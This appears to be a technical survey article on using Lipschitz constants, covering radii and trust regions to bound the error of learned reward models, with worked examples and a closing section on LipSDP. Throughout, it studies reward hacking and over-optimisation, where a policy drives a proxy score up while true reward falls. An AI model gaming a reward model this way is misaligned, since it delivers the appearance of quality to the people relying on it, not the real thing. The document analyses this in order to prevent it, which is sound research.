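# Lipschitz bounds on the error of learned reward functions inside a trust region

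## Reward models, Lipschitz constants and trust regions

A reward model is a learned function that scores an output. Developers use it in place of the true reward, the quantity they want to maximise but can observe only through limited and noisy labels. For a language model trained to answer questions, the output is a reply to a prompt, and the labels usually come from people who picked the better of two replies. Developers test the reward model on comparisons held out from training. If it does well enough, they adjust a policy (the model that writes the replies) until its replies score highly.

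Held-out comparisons test the reward model on a finite sample of ordinary replies, while the optimiser searches over anything the policy can write and favours replies the reward model overrates. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call the result an error-regret mismatch, where the reward model has low error on the data distribution but the optimised policy has large regret, meaning a large shortfall in true reward. They trace the mismatch mainly to the distribution shift that optimisation causes. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret, so the problem is how low the error must be.

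One possible remedy is to bound how fast the reward model's error can change between similar outputs. This bound is called a Lipschitz constant. If the bound holds, a small error at a checked output implies a limited error at similar outputs. Roboticists already use Lipschitz constants to decide where a learned model of a machine is safe to rely on. Applying them to reward models requires careful definitions, because several key terms have more than one meaning in this literature.

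### Learning a reward from comparisons

Tasks such as arithmetic need no learned reward because a program can check the answer, but no such program exists for helpfulness. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process in which every part is known except the reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward for helpfulness has to come from human data.

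The usual way to extract it is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Write r(s, a) for the true reward of reply a to prompt s. The probability that a person prefers a₁ to a₀ is then

P(a₁ preferred to a₀) = σ(r(s, a₁) − r(s, a₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A response has a 73 per cent chance if its reward is one unit higher than the other's, and a 95 per cent chance if it is three units higher. Developers fit a reward model r̂ by minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(s, winner) − r̂(s, loser)) over the labelled pairs, where σ is the logistic function. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes this method.

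This loss depends only on the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change it. The loss doesn't fix the unit of reward either. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the reward difference by a noise scale, and a larger scale makes labels less sensitive to the same difference. The error of the reward model and the rate at which it changes are therefore undefined until we fix a zero and a unit. Multiplying all rewards by ten, for example, makes that rate ten times larger.

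### Over-optimisation and the gold-reward experiment

Over-optimisation means optimising a reward model's score so far that it keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. People had often noticed this, but measuring it takes many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a stronger reward model, the gold reward, and treated its score as the true reward.

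Their gold model had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They kept 10 per cent of the pairs for validation, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimised against each in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The second was reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights step by step.

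They measured how far the policy had moved by its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy: the average, over replies the new policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of that reply. For best-of-n this comes to log n − (n − 1)/n, about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000 (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). With d for the square root of the divergence, and zero for the starting score, the gold reward followed

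- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the policy is back to the gold reward it started with. The reinforcement-learning peak sits at d = e^(α/β − 1). That second formula has infinite slope at the origin, and the authors say it probably fails there. The best-of-n formula has better credentials, because they settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment to 60,000. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance.

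Gao and colleagues prove that if the reward model equalled the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, the expected gold reward would keep rising with the score, even though selecting for a high score would partly select for noise. In their experiments the gold reward eventually falls, so this model cannot fully explain the results. They expect that most of the fall comes from replies outside the reward model's training distribution, where the score is less closely linked to the gold reward. The experiment does not isolate this cause, so this remains an interpretation, but it is the reason to study how error varies across replies as well as its average.

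The general shape has held up. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced it qualitatively with open models, and added runs that flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Their reward models reached only 60 to 75 per cent accuracy on validation data, which shows how low held-out accuracy can be in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best attainable gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies that square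 root by only 1.4.

Gao and colleagues name the use of a gold model instead of people as the main limitation of their design, because it misses any gap between the labels and what people really want. However, an experimenter can query the gold model on any reply and so, unlike in deployment, can measure the reward model's error everywhere.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f on a domain is the smallest number L such that

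|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L × (distance between u and v)

for every pair of inputs u and v in the domain. The logistic function σ from the Bradley-Terry formula makes a handy example. Its slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), which is greatest at x = 0, where it equals 1/4. So L = 1/4 on the entire line, and shifting a reward difference by 0.4 moves the predicted preference by at most ten percentage points. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier papers had reported 1 for this function. The value 1 is a valid bound, just four times looser than it need be.

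If the domain is restricted to x ≥ 3, the largest slope is about 0.045, which is the Lipschitz constant on that domain. A global Lipschitz constant covers all inputs a function accepts, while a local one covers a neighbourhood of one point. The local constant can be far smaller than the global one but never larger, because shrinking the domain only removes pairs of inputs from the comparison.

With many input dimensions, the gradient replaces the slope. For a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance equals the largest gradient norm on the domain. This equality can fail when the domain is not convex. For example, if a function equals 0 on one ball and 1 on another, and the gap between the balls is 0.1, its gradient is zero everywhere but its Lipschitz constant is 10. Collections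 of balls around data points, which are common in this subject, are usually not convex.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on how distance is measured. For example, one function sums the coordinates of a vector with 4,096 entries, a plausible size for a language model's internal representation. Its constant is 1 if distance is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates, 64 if it is Euclidean distance, and 4,096 if it is the largest single difference. A Lipschitz constant is therefore usable only if its domain and distance are stated.

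Ackermann and colleagues concede that distance between replies is difficult to define for language models, and suggest measuring it in a space that captures meaning, such as the model's own hidden representation (an embedding). But an embedding can place a correct proof very close to the same proof with one wrong sign. The true reward then changes sharply over a tiny distance, so its Lipschitz constant is very large.

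### Error function, support and covering radius

A bound on the reward model's error depends on the Lipschitz constant of the error function, e(x) = r̂(x) − r(x), which is the model's score minus the true reward for an input x. Gao and colleagues mention answer length as a feature that might track quality throughout the training data but not beyond it. As a toy example, let x be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose the reward model has learned that longer is better, so r̂(x) = x. The true reward equals this score up to x = 1 and then falls below it, with r(x) = x − (x − 1)² for longer answers.

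The error is zero up to x = 1 and (x − 1)² after that. Its Lipschitz constant is 0 on [0, 1], 2 on [0, 2] and 4 on [0, 3], and no finite constant holds over all lengths. An optimiser that keeps lengthening answers keeps raising the score, while the true reward peaks at 150 words and then declines. The reward model's own Lipschitz constant is 1 on every interval, so a reward model with a small Lipschitz constant can have an error with a large one.

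Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a sum or difference of two functions is at most the sum of their constants. A reward model's error is the difference between the model and the true reward, so the error's constant is at most the model's constant plus the true reward's. Engineers may be able to compute the model's constant, since they have its weights. The true reward has no weights, so they can only assume its constant or estimate it from labels.

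The support of the training data is the region from which they can be drawn, here lengths from 0 to 1. This strict notion is of little help for language models, because a model that samples without truncation gives every string some positive probability, so the support includes every string. The covering radius, also called the dispersion or fill distance, is more informative. It is the largest distance from any point of a region to its nearest data point. With labelled answers at x = 0, 0.5 and 1, the covering radius of the interval from 0 to 1 is 0.25. For the interval from 0 to 2 it is 1, the distance from the point 2 to the nearest label. The error is zero at all three labels and its slope between any two of them is also zero, so the data give no sign of the constant of 2 on the longer interval.

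Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, combine these ideas in planning for robots. Their learned function predicts a robot's next state, whereas a reward model predicts a score. They define the error as true minus learned, the opposite sign from e(x) above, but this doesn't change the Lipschitz constant. In a one-dimensional example, the error has a Lipschitz constant of 0.19 on the interval from −1 to 2, and they note that it can be larger outside. The basic step in bounding the error between data points is to multiply such a constant by the covering radius.

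### Smoothness in inputs, in reward weights and in policy weights

Papers on reward hacking and reinforcement learning often assume or encourage "smoothness" or "flatness", but the different kinds are easy to confuse. The term "Lipschitz-smooth" in optimisation theory adds to the confusion because it means that a function's gradient, not the function itself, changes at a bounded rate. The kinds of smoothness and flatness differ in what is being varied.

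Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, hold all weights fixed and vary the input image. They define the sharpness of a reward model as the average drop from r̂(x) to the lowest score within distance ρ of x. If the reward model has Lipschitz constant L in the image, this drop is at most Lρ. A small average drop over sampled images does not imply a small L, since the score can still fall steeply near a few of them.

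Other work varies the reward model's parameters and holds the reply fixed. The setting is usually bilevel reinforcement learning, where an outer problem adjusts the reward and an inner one trains a policy on it. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) assumes Lipschitz conditions with separate reward and policy parameters, and *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (2024) uses a reward that is Lipschitz-smooth in its parameters. Such assumptions help to prove that training converges, but they don't limit how much the reward can differ between neighbouring replies. For example, the linear reward model r̂(z) = w·z has a Lipschitz constant in the input z equal to the length of w, and a constant in the weights w equal to the length of the longest z. If inputs have length at most 1 and the weights have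 length 1,000, the constant is at most 1 in w but 1,000 in z.

The remaining option is to perturb the policy's parameters. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) does this for language models trained on automatically checkable rewards. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still perform well under the worst small perturbation. Kim and Sim perturb both the image and the image generator's weights, and use separate notation for the two objectives.

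Passing from policy weights to inputs is possible, at a price. Ackermann and colleagues assume a policy that outputs a continuous action with Gaussian noise Z of fixed covariance, and a reward model whose gradient in the action changes at a rate of at most b. Suppose that shifting the policy's weights within some radius lowers the expected score by at most h, and that this shift can move the average action a distance D. Then the slope of the reward model at the average action is at most

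h/D + bD/2 + b × (average size of Z).

The first term shows when the bound is useless. If changing the weights hardly moves the action, D is tiny, and the optimum looks flat only because the action barely changed. Drawing a conclusion about the reward model's accuracy requires a further assumption, that the true reward is itself Lipschitz in the action. A constant error has a Lipschitz constant of zero however large it is, and the paper states plainly that its argument leaves out flat regions where the reward model is wrong.

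### Two things called a trust region

A trusted set is a set of inputs near the data on which someone claims an error bound. Knuth and colleagues build theirs by discarding training points where the learned model does badly, then taking the union of balls of equal radius around the rest. Whether an input belongs depends only on its distance from the data.

A KL trust region is a set of policies. Aouad and colleagues write the optimisation problem as maximising the expected score subject to

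average over prompts of KL(π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)) ≤ K,

with π the new policy, π₀ the reference policy and K the budget. In practice developers often replace the hard limit with a penalty, subtracting from each reply's score a multiple of log(π/π₀), the same log-ratio that the divergence averages. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues the penalty acted like early stopping: it halted the policy sooner on the same curve of gold reward against divergence and did not lift the curve, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

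Membership of a trusted set depends on the distance between outputs, while the KL divergence depends only on their probabilities. The divergence is therefore the same whether the policy has shifted its weight to a close paraphrase of a labelled reply or to something unlike anything in the data, provided the probabilities match. Nor is it a consistent measure of progress across optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress. They add that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a tight KL budget.

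## What a known Lipschitz constant proves about unseen inputs

Suppose a developer knows a Lipschitz constant L of the error function on some set of inputs, and has checked the error at one input x₁ in that set. At any other input x in the set, the error equals the checked error plus the change between the two inputs:

e(x) = e(x₁) + (e(x) − e(x₁)).

The triangle inequality (the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes) gives |e(x)| ≤ |e(x₁)| + |e(x) − e(x₁)|. By the definition of L, the last term is at most L times the distance between x and x₁. So

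|e(x)| ≤ |e(x₁)| + L × (distance from x to x₁).

The derivation does not depend on how the model was trained or how the data were collected. Knuth and colleagues apply the same step to a robot's predicted next state, where the error is a vector, so its length replaces the absolute value.

### From one checked point to a whole region

In a region with covering radius b, every input lies within b of some checked point. Write e, without an argument, for the largest absolute error at any checked point. Then no error in the region exceeds

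ε = L·b + e.

In the one-dimensional example of Knuth and colleagues, a straight line approximates a curved function on the interval from −1 to 2. The error has Lipschitz constant L = 0.1919, the covering radius is b = 0.3633 and the largest checked error is e = 0.1161. The bound is therefore ε = L·b + e = 0.0697 + 0.1161 = 0.1858 (the paper prints 0.1859, presumably from unrounded inputs). The line is off by at most about 0.19 anywhere in the interval, including the stretches without data. The checked error makes up nearly two thirds of this bound. Halving the gaps between data points would only reduce ε to 0.151, and more data could not bring it below 0.116 unless the line fitted better.

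Here e is measured on the training points. This is valid because the bound holds for any checked points, though it would be bad practice when estimating typical error. Memorising the training labels doesn't make the bound misleadingly small either. A model that fits every label exactly has e = 0, but L is large if its predictions change sharply between the training points.

The bound limits how much true reward an optimiser can lose by maximising the learned score. Suppose every reply to a prompt within some set has a score within ε of its true reward, and the optimiser picks the reply with the highest score in that set. The true reward of that reply is at least its score minus ε. Its score is at least the score of the truly best reply in the set, which is at least the best reply's true reward minus ε. The chosen reply's true reward is therefore at most 2ε below that of the best reply, however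 hard the optimiser searches inside the set.

A single ε for the whole region is often larger than necessary, since the widest gap between checked points and the largest checked error may lie far apart. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) computes a separate bound at each input x, taking the smallest value of |e(xᵢ)| + L × (distance from x to xᵢ) over all the checked points xᵢ. The nearest checked point doesn't always give the smallest value. With L = 1, a point 0.2 away with an error of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.7, while a point 0.4 away with an error of 0.1 gives 0.5. Every version of the bound needs an L that is valid over the whole set it covers.

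Over-optimisation is a matter of overrated replies, so the sign of the error is worth keeping. With e(x) as score minus true reward, the same argument without absolute values shows that the model overrates x by at most the smallest e(xᵢ) + L × distance. If L = 1 and the model underrates a reply by 0.3, it must also underrate every reply within 0.3 of it. (With the opposite sign, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses, overrated replies have negative errors.)

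If L is large, the bound is useful only close to the data. When scores and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative beyond a distance of (1 − e)/L from the data. With e = 0.1 and L = 3, that distance is 0.3. Covering a region this finely can take many labels. *SurCo* (Ferber, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on learned costs for combinatorial optimisation, proves that keeping L·b below a tolerance t in d dimensions requires a number of points at least proportional to (L/t)^d. Halving the tolerance multiplies this minimum by 4 in two dimensions, by about 1,000 in ten and by about 10³⁰ in a hundred.

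### The error's constant and the model's constant

In all of these formulas, L is the Lipschitz constant of the error function. By the triangle inequality, L is at most L_m + L_r and at least |L_m − L_r|, where L_m is the reward model's constant and L_r is the true reward's.

If L_r and L_m are both 2, the error's Lipschitz constant can be anything from 0 (the model matches the true reward up to an additive constant) to 4 (the model falls at slope 2 where the true reward rises at slope 2). If the developer smooths the model until L_m = 0, the error's constant must be 2, which rules out both the best case and the worst case. The model then has the lowest possible Lipschitz constant, but it gives every reply the same score, so its error varies exactly as fast as the true reward does.

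If the true reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, it can change between two replies by at most L_r times their distance, so a reward model whose score changes by more than that has the difference between them wrong. Ackermann and colleagues use this in their proof about reward hacking, which shows that an overly sharp reward model incurs extra error on the Bradley-Terry comparisons when the true reward is Lipschitz. A model that stays within the bound can still be wrong about the difference.

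When L_m + L_r is the only available value for L, the error bound never gives a better guarantee than ignoring the reward model and extrapolating from the labels. Suppose a labelled reply has both score and true reward equal to 2, and a new reply at distance 0.5 scores 2.3. With L_m = 1 and L_r = 2, the error bound is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the new reply's true reward is at least 0.8. But the label and L_r alone imply that it is at least 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The same holds for other values because the score can rise by at most L_m times the distance, and the error bound subtracts that amount in addition to L_r times the distance. The reward model can improve the guarantee only if there is separate evidence that its error varies more slowly than the sum allows.

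*Dreaming machine learning* (2019) extrapolates from labels in this way. It works on financial markets and forecasts the next reward as a Lipschitz extension of the rewards already observed, with no separately trained reward model.

### Why the data permit no tighter bound

Real errors seldom grow at the maximum rate in the least convenient direction, so the bound looks wasteful. A theorem of McShane's on extending Lipschitz functions implies that it can't be tightened without further information. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, give the two functions behind it, which for checked errors e(xᵢ) are

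- an upper function, the smallest over i of e(xᵢ) + L × (distance from x to xᵢ),
- a lower function, the largest over i of e(xᵢ) − L × (distance from x to xᵢ).

Every function that agrees with the checks and has Lipschitz constant at most L lies between the lower and upper functions. The upper function is the upper bound on the signed error, and it is also a possible error function. It is the minimum of a set of terms, one for each checked point, and it changes at a rate of at most L because each term does. At a checked point xⱼ, the j-th term equals e(xⱼ), and no other term is smaller because the checked errors obey L. The upper function is therefore consistent with the checks and L, and it reaches the bound at every input simultaneously. Someone who has only the checks and L cannot tell it apart from the real error function.

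In the toy example of answer length, the error is zero at every label and L = 2 on lengths up to 200 words. A 200-word answer lies at distance 1 from the nearest label, so its error could be anywhere from −2 to 2. Its score is 2, so its true reward could be anywhere from 0 to 4, and is in fact 1. The width of that range, 4, is twice L times the distance to the nearest label, which Sanjuan and colleagues give as the maximum for any data.

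Ferber and colleagues derive their guarantee for the simplest predictor, which copies the value of the nearest data point, and leave open whether a more sophisticated predictor would need fewer points. In the worst case, no predictor needs fewer. If all the labels are equal, then at the point of the region farthest from the data, the upper and lower functions lie L·b above and L·b below the shared label, so any prediction there differs from at least one of them by at least L·b.

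In *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions*, Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues (2012) reached the same conclusion about certifying machines from a fixed set of old test results. They bound how much a system's output can change when one input varies, and use McShane's theorem to prove that their bound is the smallest that can be derived from the data and the Lipschitz constants. They point out that the function may be the difference between a physical system and a model of it, which makes it an error function in the sense used here.

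One of their examples has a closed formula that shows how a loose constant weakens the bound. Take a straight line of slope 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, observed at five evenly spaced points including both ends. Its output varies by exactly 1, and the five values and the constant L = 1 are enough to prove this. With L = 3, the smallest provable bound on the variation is 1.5, and using nine points instead of five lowers it only to 1.25. More data compensate for a loose constant only by narrowing the gaps between points. In another of their examples, based on a physical system, 2 of the 32 data points determined the answer, and removing the other 30 would not have changed it.

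Although the bound can't be improved, it limits the error without predicting it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this distinction for policies. It assumes that some non-decreasing function of a policy's distance from the starting policy caps the proxy reward's overestimate. A particular optimiser may never find a policy whose overestimate reaches that cap. Allowing a larger distance can raise the cap even if the policies within reach avoid the regions where the errors are. The paper treats establishing such a cap for a real evaluator as a separate empirical problem, and establishing L is one too.

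### Distance to data as a measure of uncertainty

If error can grow only with distance from the data, an optimiser can discourage large errors by penalising distance. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, develop this idea for problems where the data set is fixed and the optimiser searches a function learned from it. The plain distance to the nearest data point has kinks wherever the nearest point changes, which is awkward for methods that follow gradients. They replace half the squared distance with a smoothed version,

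s(x) = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)),

where σ sets the amount of smoothing. (They add a constant to keep it positive, which cancels in the result.) With N data points, a nearest point x_c and a constant L for the error, they prove that

|e(x)| ≤ |e(x_c)| + √2 · L · √(s(x) + σ² log N).

The proof starts from the basic bound, |e(x_c)| plus L times the distance to x_c, and uses the fact that the smoothed minimum is at most σ² log N below the true one. The smoothed bound reduces to the basic bound as σ goes to zero, but is looser at larger σ. With a million data points and σ = 0.1, its second term is about 0.53 L at an isolated data point, even though the distance to the data there is zero.

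In return, the penalty has useful gradients. Suh and colleagues prove that if σ shrinks gradually to zero, gradient descent on s ends at a data point with probability one, given a random start and suitable step sizes. The usual alternative, the disagreement among several separately trained models, can have minima away from all data. Suh and colleagues also show that s(x) equals, up to a constant, −σ² times the log-probability density of the data after blurring with Gaussian noise of width σ. A network can learn the gradient of this log-density, and an optimiser can follow it to stay near the data without comparing each candidate with a million stored points.

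The bound still depends on L, which Suh and colleagues concede is hard to obtain without structured knowledge of the true function. They suggest estimating it statistically from slopes between pairs of data points. Their penalty uses a free weight in place of L, so the optimiser can use distance from the data to move toward safer inputs, but the size of the possible error remains unknown without L.

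### Errors that comparisons can measure

The derivation began with a checked error e(x₁), which preference data don't supply. Comparisons leave an arbitrary offset in the reward for each prompt, and that offset becomes part of the error. It can also make the error's Lipschitz constant much larger. If two prompts are paraphrases at distance 0.1, adding 100 to the true reward of every reply to one of them doesn't change any preference or make any reply a better choice, but the error's Lipschitz constant across the two prompts rises to roughly 1,000.

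The remedy is to fix a reference reply a₀ for each prompt s and measure everything relative to it:

(r̂(s, a) − r̂(s, a₀)) − (r(s, a) − r(s, a₀)).

The relative error of a reply is its reward error minus the reward error of the reference reply a₀ to the same prompt, so any arbitrary amount added to all of a prompt's rewards cancels. The relative error is zero at a₀, which gives one known value for every prompt, even a prompt that no one has labelled. If the reward error has Lipschitz constant L across replies to the same prompt, the magnitude of a reply's relative error is at most L times its distance from a₀. Using labels from one prompt to tighten the bound on another requires the stronger assumption that the relative error has a known Lipschitz constant across prompts.

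Labels are also noisy. Suppose 100 people independently compare a pair of replies and 73 prefer the first. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that share into a reward difference of about 1, with a standard error of about 0.23. With a single label, the observed share is 0 or 1, and the formula gives an infinite difference. So e must include an allowance for measurement error that is large enough for all the checked pairs at once, and the bound then holds only with some probability.

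Noise is a worse problem for estimating L. Knuth and colleagues assume a deterministic system, and note that two samples with the same input and different outputs would make their estimate of the constant unbounded, because it divides by the distance between inputs. Nearly identical inputs can also make the estimate far too large. If two replies lie 0.01 apart and noise shifts their measured rewards by 0.1 in opposite directions, the apparent slope is 20 even where the true reward is flat.

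Sanjuan and colleagues deal with noise by replacing the observed values with fitted ones, chosen to minimise the average misfit plus a multiple of the fitted values' Lipschitz constant. If they score the misfit with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small misfits and linear for large ones, the fitted constant is always below that of the raw data, provided the raw constant is finite and positive. If they use the absolute misfit, a small enough penalty can leave the data unchanged. Either way, the constant describes the fitted values, so a guarantee built on it is false if the true reward is rougher than the fit. We can't tell from the data alone whether a steep difference was noise.

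### Choosing a distance between texts

Neither L nor b means much alone, because doubling every distance halves L and doubles b but leaves their product unchanged. Sullivan and colleagues build the constants into the distance. They give each input coordinate its own constant and define the distance between two inputs as the sum of the coordinate differences, each multiplied by its constant. A function satisfies all the constants exactly when its values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between them. On this reading, claiming a Lipschitz constant for the reward of texts means claiming to know, in units of reward, how much two texts can differ in quality, which is a good part of what the reward model was supposed to learn.

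A finite Lipschitz constant is easy to get but may be useless. If the distance is 0 between identical texts and 1 between different texts, every bounded error function has a finite constant equal to its range. The bound on the error at any unchecked text is then at least as large as that range.

Counting edited words is a more natural distance, but the resulting bound can be nearly as uninformative. Inserting "not" into "this medicine is safe with alcohol" changes one word and reverses the advice. If the true reward falls by 4 units, its Lipschitz constant is at least 4 per word. An error function with that constant could reach 40 at a reply ten words away from a perfectly scored one, when a gap of 3 units already means a 95 per cent preference. A good reward model reduces this problem because the bound depends on the error's constant, and the error doesn't change if the model's score also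 falls by 4 units. But if the model misses even one single-word change that can move the error across its full range, the bound is vacuous at every unchecked text.

Distances between embeddings track meaning more closely, but two different texts can have the same embedding. In the definition that Sanjuan and colleagues use, unequal values at distance zero make the Lipschitz constant infinite. Suppose two replies to a prompt share an embedding, their true rewards differ by 2, and the reward model computes its score from the embedding alone. Both replies get the same score, so their errors differ by 2, at least one error has size 1 or more, and no finite L can hold. Exact matches may be rare among long vectors, but if the errors differed by 2 at a distance of 0.001, L would still have to be at least 2,000.

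A related problem arises when the true reward is all or nothing, such as 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one. Ferber and colleagues prove that a function has an infinite Lipschitz constant if its inputs form one connected region and its outputs fall into separate clusters. The theorem does not apply to a finite list of texts with distinct embeddings, because the texts are isolated points. It does apply if the all-or-nothing reward is extended to the whole embedding space, because every path from a correct proof to an incorrect one then crosses a jump in the reward.

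Sullivan and colleagues mention a weaker assumption than Lipschitz continuity, the Hölder condition, which caps the change by a power of the distance. With the square root as the cap, the outputs for two inputs 0.01 apart may differ by 0.1, so the function can be very steep at short range, but it still can't change at distance zero. To cover texts that share an embedding but have different errors, the condition must let the error change by up to L times the distance plus a fixed amount δ. The same derivation then gives ε = L·b + e + δ. But δ is the largest change in error between texts with the same embedding, and finding it requires labelling such pairs, including pairs that nobody has written yet.

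A developer could also learn the distance, as Sanjuan and colleagues do to predict breeding results on pig farms from months of climate and production records. They weight each coordinate by how much it helps prediction, allow weights of zero, and prove their theorems for whatever distance results. This is risky for reward models because a feature that barely varies in the labelled data doesn't help prediction there, so its weight can end up at zero. If all the labelled answers were about 100 words long, a 300-word answer that matched one of them in every other feature would be at distance zero from it. The covering radius and the checked errors would both look small, but an optimiser that lengthened its answers would leave the region where the error is under control, and the learned distance would not reflect the change.

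## Computing upper bounds from a network's weights

A reward model's weights determine its own Lipschitz constant, L_m, so a developer can in principle compute it without any labels. In practice, developers usually have to settle for an upper bound. A guarantee based on an overestimate of L_m is weaker than it could be but still true, whereas one based on an underestimate may be false. Methods for finding upper bounds differ in how tight their bounds are and how large a network they can handle.

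### Multiplying the layers

The simplest neural networks alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies a vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector (the bias). An activation function then acts on each entry separately. The most common one, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so it never increases a distance. A linear layer stretches Euclidean distances by at most the largest singular value of its matrix W, written ‖W‖. When functions run one after another, their Lipschitz constants multiply at worst. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, state the resulting bound for a network with K linear layers:

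L_m ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

The product of the layers' norms takes seconds to compute even for big matrices, but it can be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x| and has Lipschitz constant 1. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x) and has norm √2. Its second layer adds the two entries and also has norm √2, so the product is 2. The second layer stretches by √2 only when both entries change by the same amount in the same direction, but the first layer always moves them in opposite directions, and ReLU then holds one of them still. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. Overestimating by a factor of √2 at each of 20 layers would make the bound about 1,000 times too high.

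Computing L_m exactly is not a realistic alternative for large networks. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that the task is NP-hard, and Kim and colleagues cite this result for fully connected and convolutional networks. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can compute the exact constant of every network in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be easy. For |x|, it is enough to check which units are active on each side of zero. The theorem also does not rule out fast upper bounds that come close to L_m on the networks people train in practice.

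Virmaux and Scaman's own method, SeqLip, searches for the maximum heuristically, so its answer can fall below L_m and isn't a guaranteed upper bound. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020) reject it for certification for that reason in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*.

### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, improve on the product by taking account of what each hidden unit does to a change in its input. Compare two inputs to the network, and let u be the difference they make to the input of one hidden unit and v the difference they make to its output. ReLU never falls as its input rises, and never rises faster than its input, so v lies between 0 and u. The paper's term for this is slope restriction on the interval from 0 to 1, and sigmoid and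 tanh have the same property. A single inequality expresses it:

v(u − v) ≥ 0.

This quadratic constraint leaves out everything else about the activation, including where its kink lies, but it is simple enough to combine with the linear layers.

For a network with one hidden layer, let d be the difference between the two inputs. The hidden units' inputs then differ by u = W₀d and the network's outputs by W₁v. Proving that L_m is at most √ρ means proving that |W₁v|² ≤ ρ|d|². The method, LipSDP, looks for non-negative multipliers λᵢ, one for each hidden unit, such that

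|W₁v|² − ρ|d|² + 2 Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0 for all vectors d and v.

For any differences the network can produce, every term of the sum is zero or positive. So if the whole expression is never positive, |W₁v|² − ρ|d|² can't be positive either, which is the claim. The expression is quadratic in d and v, so it is never positive exactly when the symmetric matrix representing it has no positive eigenvalue. The matrix's entries are linear in ρ and the multipliers. Minimising ρ under this condition is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software solves to its global minimum. Anyone can check the resulting multipliers by computing the matrix's eigenvalues, without trusting the software that found them.

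For |x|, the inputs to the two hidden units change by d and −d. With ρ and both multipliers equal to 1, the left side simplifies to −(v₁ − v₂ − d)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore certifies the exact constant, 1, whereas the product gave 2.

It does worse on g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1). The first unit is active only above 0 and the second only below −1, so the slope of g is 0 or 1 and its Lipschitz constant is 1. But the quadratic constraint v(u − v) ≥ 0 also holds for an activation that returns its input unchanged. With that activation, the same weights give 2x + 1, which has slope 2. A proof that uses only the quadratic constraint covers both networks, so it can't certify a bound below 2, which is also the product bound.

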